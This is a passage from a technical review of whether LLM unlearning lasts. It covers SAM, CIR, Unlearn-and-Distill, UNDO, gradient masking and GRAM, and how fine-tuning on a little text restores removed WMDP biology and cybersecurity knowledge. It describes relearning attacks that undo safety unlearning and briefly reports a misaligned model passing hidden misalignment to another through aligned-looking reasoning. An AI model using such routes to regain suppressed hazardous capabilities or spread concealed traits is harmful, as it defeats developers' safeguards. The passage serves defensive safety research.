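where ρ is the size of the change.

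On the biology questions of WMDP, Zephyr-7B scored 26% after unlearning, with or without SAM.

| Fine-tuning on forget-set text | NPO | NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| 20 examples, one pass | 43% | 30% |
| 20 examples, three passes | 63% | 41% |
| 60 examples, one pass | 63% | 55% |

SAM delayed recovery considerably, but 60 examples undid most of its effect. It did not help in Singh and colleagues' test on historical facts, though the models with SAM had forgotten less to begin with.

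Sharpness and dormant knowledge may be two descriptions of the same thing. In the toy model, the slope of the relearning loss is 1 at the suppressed setting and 0.01 at the nearly untrained one, because w1 is still large in the suppressed model. Penalising that slope would shrink w1, whereas matching the outputs does not. If this is right, SAM works by removing some of the hidden structure, and combining it with a KL target would be worth trying.

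Slower recovery after training with SAM is causal evidence about the method, but it doesn't isolate the effect of sharpness, because SAM also changes which weights move and how far. Fan and colleagues got similar but smaller gains from adding random noise during training and from averaging the weights over time.

### Representations shared with retained skills

A concept may also survive because other skills need the same parts of the network. Sondej and Yang (2025) point out in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* that a model can stop completing "The capital of France is" with "Paris" by forgetting either the fact or what a capital is. When they applied ordinary unlearning to this sentence, it also disrupted "The capital of Spain is Madrid", 84% as strongly as the target sentence. Later fine-tuning on almost any text about capitals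 would repair the general idea, and the model would answer "Paris" again.

One study compared 50 unlearning runs and found that fine-tuning reversed only the forgetting that came after the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1%. The researchers chose that threshold by trial and error, so the exact figure means little. They also tried removing the directions most common across texts from the activations and gradients before computing each weight update. They report that this lowered accuracy after relearning more than 30 times as much as the best competing method, with far less damage to general performance.

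The benefit was smaller in a later comparison in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. Llama-3.1-8B originally answered 57.6% of the cybersecurity questions correctly. After unlearning and relearning on other facts, it scored 55.8% with a standard loss and 37.2% when the shared directions were removed from the updates. For RMU, removing them lowered the score only from 54.6% to 50.5%.

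The same work offers a mathematical reason for the pattern. In a simplified model of training, the share of a change that relearning reverses along a given direction is about

1 − exp(−c × σ² × number of steps)

where σ is how widely activations vary along that direction and c is a constant. A direction with a tenth of the variation takes a hundred times as many steps to recover. Unlearning mostly moves a model along the directions of greatest variation, which fine-tuning restores first. However, an unlearning loss that ignored those directions made little difference on its own (52.0% instead of 55.8%). It helped more in combination with the filtered updates, reaching 31.6%.

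Kodama and colleagues could run a cleaner test on their small networks because they controlled whether clauses shared variables. When the clauses shared variables, fine-tuning on other clauses brought back the removed one sooner. The median recovery time fell from 37 epochs to 25 after gradient ascent and from 14 to 6 after task-vector unlearning, and fewer runs failed.

In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six language models of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, using a method that separated representations of biology from those of other subjects to different degrees. For the same amount of forgetting, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the others with two unlearning methods, and slightly less with a third method. This is good causal evidence that shared representations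 make unlearning more damaging. But the researchers did not fine-tune the models afterwards, so it remains open whether separation also makes forgetting last.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a related theoretical possibility, that unlearning makes a model less likely to give answers containing the knowledge without changing which of those answers is most likely. Loosely related text could then make such answers likely again, and the correct one would still be the most likely. The argument applies only to knowledge added by fine-tuning, because its assumptions do not hold for pretraining.

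Shared representations alone can't explain the oracle-matching result. A student that can add must represent digits, which multiplication also uses. But the fresh student had learned addition from the same oracle and was still slow to learn multiplication. The pretrained student must have kept something beyond what the retained skills required, unless its extra training had made it a faster learner in general.

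### Replacing the weights after training

Most of these interventions change how a model trains, which alters several properties at once. A more direct test is to replace part of a finished model and see whether it still relearns quickly. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) did this with speech-recognition models that learned one language and then trained only on another. The models forgot the first language through ordinary training, with no unlearning objective. One model switched from German to French, and within 4,000 updates it recognised German hardly better than if it had ignored the audio.

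The models nevertheless relearned their lost language 14% faster than models that had never been trained on it. They also learned it faster than models first trained on a related language, a kind of control the Korean experiment lacked. Most of the remaining traces were in the lowest four of the twelve layers that process the sound. When Plantinga and colleagues replaced the earliest layers with those of a model without that history, a significant part of the advantage disappeared, so the weights in those layers were partly responsible for the faster relearning.

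For KL minimisation, the closest equivalent is Lee and colleagues' comparison of two students that differed only in their starting weights. This comparison can't show why the original model's weights sped up relearning. Training may have moved them too little, left the model in a sharp region or preserved parts that other skills used. Replacing one group of layers at a time in the pretrained student, then training it to match the oracle again, would at least show where the advantage is stored.

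## When does KL minimisation leave the concept behind?

KL minimisation can pass on a model's other abilities without the concept if the student's starting weights do not contain it. In the oracle-matching experiment, two students had the same loss, teacher and data, but only the one that started from random weights was slow to learn the forgotten skill. A developer without an oracle can suppress the concept in the original model with any quick method, then train a new network to reproduce the suppressed model's outputs. The new network needs about as many training steps as the original did. Damaging the old weights instead of discarding them takes less compute, but the result is somewhat less robust.

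### A suppressed model as the teacher

Lee and colleagues call the full version Unlearn-and-Distill. They tested it on the same small models as before, with either Korean or multiplication and division as the skill to forget. The first step is ordinary unlearning with gradient difference, MaxEnt or RMU. It needs labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data.

In the second step, a randomly initialised student with the same architecture minimises forward KL, KL(suppressed model || student), with the suppressed model now serving as the reference, or teacher. The training text is the original pretraining data, including the Korean, and it needs no labels because the teacher supplies the target for every token. A MaxEnt teacher makes its normal predictions on English text, but on Korean text it gives every token in the vocabulary nearly the same probability. The student therefore learns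 to recognise Korean from about a billion tokens of it, but the loss never rewards it for predicting the next Korean word.

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the teachers, the students and a model trained on filtered data, again at ten learning rates. Every student relearned the skill more slowly than its teacher, both on average and at the worst-case learning rate. Some students relearned it at close to the same pace as the filtered model.

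The student that learned arithmetic from an RMU teacher was the least impressive. Its teacher was already poor, having lost more addition and subtraction than the MaxEnt teacher while keeping more multiplication and division. Lee and colleagues suspect that the student's robustness depends on how well the teacher separates the two pairs of operations. This makes sense, because a teacher that still solves some multiplication problems also teaches some multiplication. For the same reason, a concept that the teacher suppresses only on certain kinds of prompt could pass to the student through other training text.

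### Damaging the old weights

The cheaper version is called UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. It has three steps:

1. Suppress the concept in the original model, for example with MaxEnt.
2. Copy the suppressed model and damage all the copy's weights.
3. Train the damaged copy by forward KL to reproduce the outputs of the undamaged suppressed model.

In the small-model experiments, training stopped when the copy had regained 95% of its teacher's performance on the retain set, or after one pass through the pretraining data. The damage follows a simple formula:

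damaged weight = (1 − α) × suppressed weight + α × β × noise

The noise consists of random values like those used to initialise a new network. The mixing coefficient α ranges from 0 to 1 and sets how much of each old weight is removed, while β sets the size of the noise. The model is unchanged when α = 0. When α and β are both 1, noise replaces the old weights entirely and UNDO becomes Unlearn-and-Distill.

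Suppose a weight is 0.50 and the random number is −0.20. Lee and colleagues used α = 0.6 and β = 0.1 when comparing UNDO with other methods. With these settings, the damaged weight is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × (−0.20) = 0.188. Almost all of the change comes from shrinking the weight rather than from the noise. This matches what they found when they varied both settings. Raising α made the model more robust but took more compute to repair, whereas β had much less effect. Noise helped mainly when α was only 0.1, and values of β below 1 usually worked at least as well as 1.

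The two-weight model from the previous section suggests why shrinking might help. Its suppressed version has w1 = 1, which still detects the concept, and w2 = 0, which keeps the result from reaching the output. Shrinking with α = 0.6 and no noise reduces w1 to 0.4. The output is still zero, matching the teacher's, so distillation leaves w1 unchanged. Relearning half of the original output now takes 17 steps, compared with 6 without shrinking and 56 for the nearly untrained version. In a real network, distillation would repair the weights that retained skills need, but weights that only the concept used would stay damaged. Weights used by both would also recover, which may be one reason why mild damage gives only mild protection.

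### How compute buys robustness

To measure the protection, Lee and colleagues place each model's performance on the forgotten skill, after relearning, on a scale between two others:

robustness = (UNDO − MaxEnt alone) / (data filtering − MaxEnt alone)

A score of 0 means UNDO was no better than MaxEnt, and a score of 1 means the model resisted relearning as well as one trained on filtered data. The experiments used values of α from 0.1 to 0.8, with β = 0.1 and five random seeds.

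For Korean, robustness rose roughly in proportion to compute, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. For multiplication and division, α had to reach about 0.55 before relearning slowed meaningfully. Repairing the damage at α = 0.6 took about 35% of the pretraining corpus in the language setting and 20% in the arithmetic setting. At its strongest, UNDO matched data filtering with 60–80% of the compute of retraining from scratch.

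That saving is smaller than it looks. Lee and colleagues measure compute in training steps, but each distillation step also has to run the teacher on the same text. This forward pass takes roughly a third of the compute of an ordinary training step, so 60–80% of the steps would use about 80–107% as much compute as retraining. The comparison also leaves out the original model's pretraining. This is fair for a developer who already has the model, but someone without one would use less compute by filtering the data and training once. UNDO's clearer advantage is that it needs few labels.

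### A larger model

Lee and colleagues also tried using UNDO to make Gemma-2-2B forget WMDP biology and cybersecurity knowledge. They set α = 0.25 and β = 0, which shrank each weight by a quarter before distillation. UNDO made models unlearned with either MaxEnt or RMU more resistant to relearning, but it lowered MMLU accuracy by 4.88 points on average. Other methods reached a similar balance between robustness and general ability, whereas UNDO had been well ahead of them in the small models.

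The paper attributes this to a limited budget for distillation. Gemma-2-2B was pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, and the distillation used 300 million, or 0.015% of that. So little distillation could repair only light damage to the model.

| α (β = 0) | MMLU accuracy after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

Setting α to 0.6 had worked well in the small models but reduced Gemma to guessing. Lee and colleagues also lacked Gemma's pretraining data, so they used web pages, Wikipedia and synthetic conversations instead, which may have covered less. They expect that AI companies, with more compute and the original data, would not have this problem.

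The explanation is plausible, because the small models recovered from the same amount of damage when they had enough data, but it remains a prediction. Distilling on 35% of Gemma's corpus would take 700 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times as many as the experiment used. So far, the evidence that UNDO can match data filtering comes only from models with 100 and 300 million parameters.

### Can removal be both cheap and robust?

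Bruce Lee, the first author of this work, thinks that removing a capability may unavoidably take a lot of effort. In his view, training gives a network whatever weights are useful for prediction, and the same weights support many behaviours. A capability is a product of this structure, not a separate part of it, so removing the capability means rebuilding the structure, and the effort grows with how much has to change. On this view, a method that changes little can only suppress the capability.

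Lee thinks heavy damage is necessary but not sufficient, because the developer must still repair the model and check that the capability doesn't return. He suggests that robust removal with little effort may be an incoherent goal for today's networks. He makes an exception for future networks sparse enough for researchers to interpret fully, and accepts that low-effort suppression is adequate for some risks.

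UNDO's results fit this view but are weak evidence for it. UNDO has to repair the whole network because its method damages the whole network. A method that damaged only the parts used for the concept might need hardly any repair. The dispute therefore depends on whether some parts of the network are used only for that concept and a method can find them.

Sondej and Yang claim that for individual facts it does. Their method, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), is the one from the previous section that removes common directions before each update. An update to a layer's weights is the product of the activations that enter the layer and the gradients that come back from the loss, and CIR filters both:

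update = (gradients − common directions) × (activations − common directions)

Sondej and Yang remove the average and 24 other directions from the activations, and the average and 36 other directions from the gradients. What remains should be more specific to the fact.

Sondej and Yang first combined CIR, which is not a form of KL minimisation, with losses on the model's outputs. One of these raised the outputs' entropy, as MaxEnt does, and the best one directly lowered the logit of the correct answer. It stopped the model from recalling answers, but the model could still recognise the right one in a multiple-choice question. They got better results with a loss that changes what the feed-forward blocks inside the network produce. This is another reason to doubt that a better output target alone would be enough.

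The CIR experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and WMDP facts, following Deeb and Roger's design with 100 epochs of relearning. CIR outperformed Circuit Breakers, which disrupts a model's internal representations of harmful text, by a factor of 30. It took less than three seconds of GPU time per fact.

The factor of 30 mostly reflects how small the lasting effect of Circuit Breakers was. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so if CIR lowered it 30 times as much, Circuit Breakers lowered it by at most a few points. The question sets are fairly small, with 112 questions in biology and 165 in cybersecurity. However, the stopping rule favoured the older methods. CIR had to stop once the prediction loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%, while the others could continue until it had risen by 3%. Under the stricter limit, none of the older methods lowered accuracy by more than one point.

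Removing common directions had a smaller but still substantial effect in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, the later comparison from the previous section. About three-fifths of the model's above-chance accuracy had not returned after relearning, and a modified loss function raised this to four-fifths.

These results count against the claim that no low-compute method can work, at least when the model must forget separate facts and the attacker doesn't have those facts. Lee's experiments are a harder test because the model must forget a broad skill and is then fine-tuned on that skill. CIR might fail this test because it would leave alone the directions most common in Korean text, which would include much of what makes the text Korean. Using CIR to make Lee's small model forget Korean, and then fine-tuning it on Korean, would show whether the two positions conflict.

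Lee considers damage to the model necessary, which seems to conflict with Sondej and Yang's finding that unlearning survived fine-tuning only if it had caused almost no general damage. The difference may depend on who repairs the model. UNDO repairs it before release, using a teacher whose outputs lack the concept. If a developer instead releases a damaged model, the attacker repairs it, and the concept may return along with the abilities that were damaged.

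### Shared starting weights

A student can acquire a hidden concept from its own starting weights or from its teacher. The second route may threaten Unlearn-and-Distill, because the suppressed teacher still has the concept in its weights, and a model's outputs can carry information that a reader would not notice. Researchers call this subliminal learning. A July 2025 study on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* found that a misaligned model can make another model misaligned through written reasoning that looks aligned. If traits can pass between models this way, English predictions from a teacher with suppressed Korean might conceivably help the student learn Korean.

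The transfer depends on the two models having started from the same weights, for a reason that a short calculation makes clear. Suppose that they did, and that the teacher's weights have since changed by a small amount Δ. On any text, the two models' logits then differ by about JΔ, where J is a table of how strongly each logit responds to each weight. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by η × JᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. Multiplying this change by Δ shows whether the student moves towards the teacher:

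(student's change) · Δ = η × |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The student's weights never move away from the teacher's, and they move towards them whenever the outputs differ, even on text unrelated to the trait. Forward KL has the same effect when the outputs are close, because it is then approximately a weighted squared difference between the logits.

If the student starts from different random weights than the teacher, weights at the same position in the two networks have unrelated functions, so training the student to match the teacher's outputs does not particularly push its weights toward the teacher's. This fits the result in Unlearn-and-Distill that freshly initialised students relearned slowly.

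UNDO is less clearly safe, since its student is a shrunken copy of its teacher. Distillation could pull the student's weights partway back towards the teacher's, including those that hold the suppressed concept. The calculation covers only small changes, so it doesn't show how strong this pull would be after heavy damage. One could measure it by distilling the same damaged student from a suppressed teacher that had started from different random weights. If the student then relearned the concept more slowly than it does after distillation from the original teacher, some of the concept must have come from the original teacher.

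### Keeping the concept out during pretraining

A developer who knows in advance what a model should not learn has other options, the simplest of which is to filter the training data. O'Brien and colleagues did this for dangerous biology with a list of keywords, and in one version a small classifier then checked some of the flagged documents. The filters took less than 1% of the training compute, so labelling a whole corpus can take little compute if some mistakes are acceptable. The stricter filter, which used only the keywords, discarded about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models kept their unrelated abilities and resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards added after training could withstand. However, they could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, and O'Brien and colleagues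 concede that a determined attacker could train for longer.

Selective Gradient Masking instead confines the concept to a small part of the network. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and let articles labelled as biology change only a few reserved weights. After training, they set those weights to zero. Relearning biology to the level of an ordinary model then took 350 steps, or 92 million tokens. It also took 350 steps for a model whose training data excluded articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment, and 325 for one whose data excluded only biology articles. An RMU model took 50. The method needs 5–6% more compute to reach the same general performance. Its main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates missing labels, because unlabelled biology text also tends to change the reserved weights.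 Some of its resistance to relearning may reflect a slightly weaker model. Late in relearning, it did no better than a filtered-data model whose training was stopped early, at the same general performance.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every feed-forward block. Text on a subject always trains that subject's module, but trains the shared weights only some of the time (30% or 50%, depending on the experiment). A developer can delete a module to remove its subject from the model, or keep the module for trusted users. With four modules, one training run allows 16 combinations of knowledge.

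Their experiment on children's stories also tested MaxEnt, using models trained on data without the forgotten topics as controls. Each score below is the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would give the same prediction loss on those topics, so 1 means nothing is missing. Relearning took 75 steps on 128 text samples for each topic.

| Method | Before relearning | After relearning | Share of the gap to 1 closed |
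|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 | 41% |
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 | 38% |
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 | 89% |

The filtered models closed 41% of the gap by learning the topics for the first time. MaxEnt closed more than twice that share, which is good evidence that it had suppressed the topics. GRAM behaved like filtering, apparently because of the restriction on the shared weights. When Roland and colleagues let every text train the shared weights, GRAM's score after relearning rose to 0.97, and deleting a module gave almost no lasting protection.

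GRAM also stayed close to data filtering on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code, in models of up to 5 billion parameters. The gap between retained and removed subjects widened as the models grew. But relearning in these tests used about half a million tokens per subject, a tiny fraction of what O'Brien and colleagues used, so GRAM may not withstand a heavier attack. The tests also measured prediction loss, not whether the model could help with a dangerous task. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the results as preliminary and says that none of the company's production models use GRAM.

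Which method needs the least compute depends on which models a developer wants. Filtering takes about one training run for each restricted version, while GRAM provides several versions for roughly the compute of one run. UNDO adds most of a second run to the original training, but it is the only one of these methods that a developer can still use if the concern arises after pretraining. Many developers already distil large models into smaller ones to make them cheaper to run, and Lee and colleagues point out that suppressing a concept first would then add very little compute. Their students were the same size as their teachers, so the protection still needs testing in smaller students.
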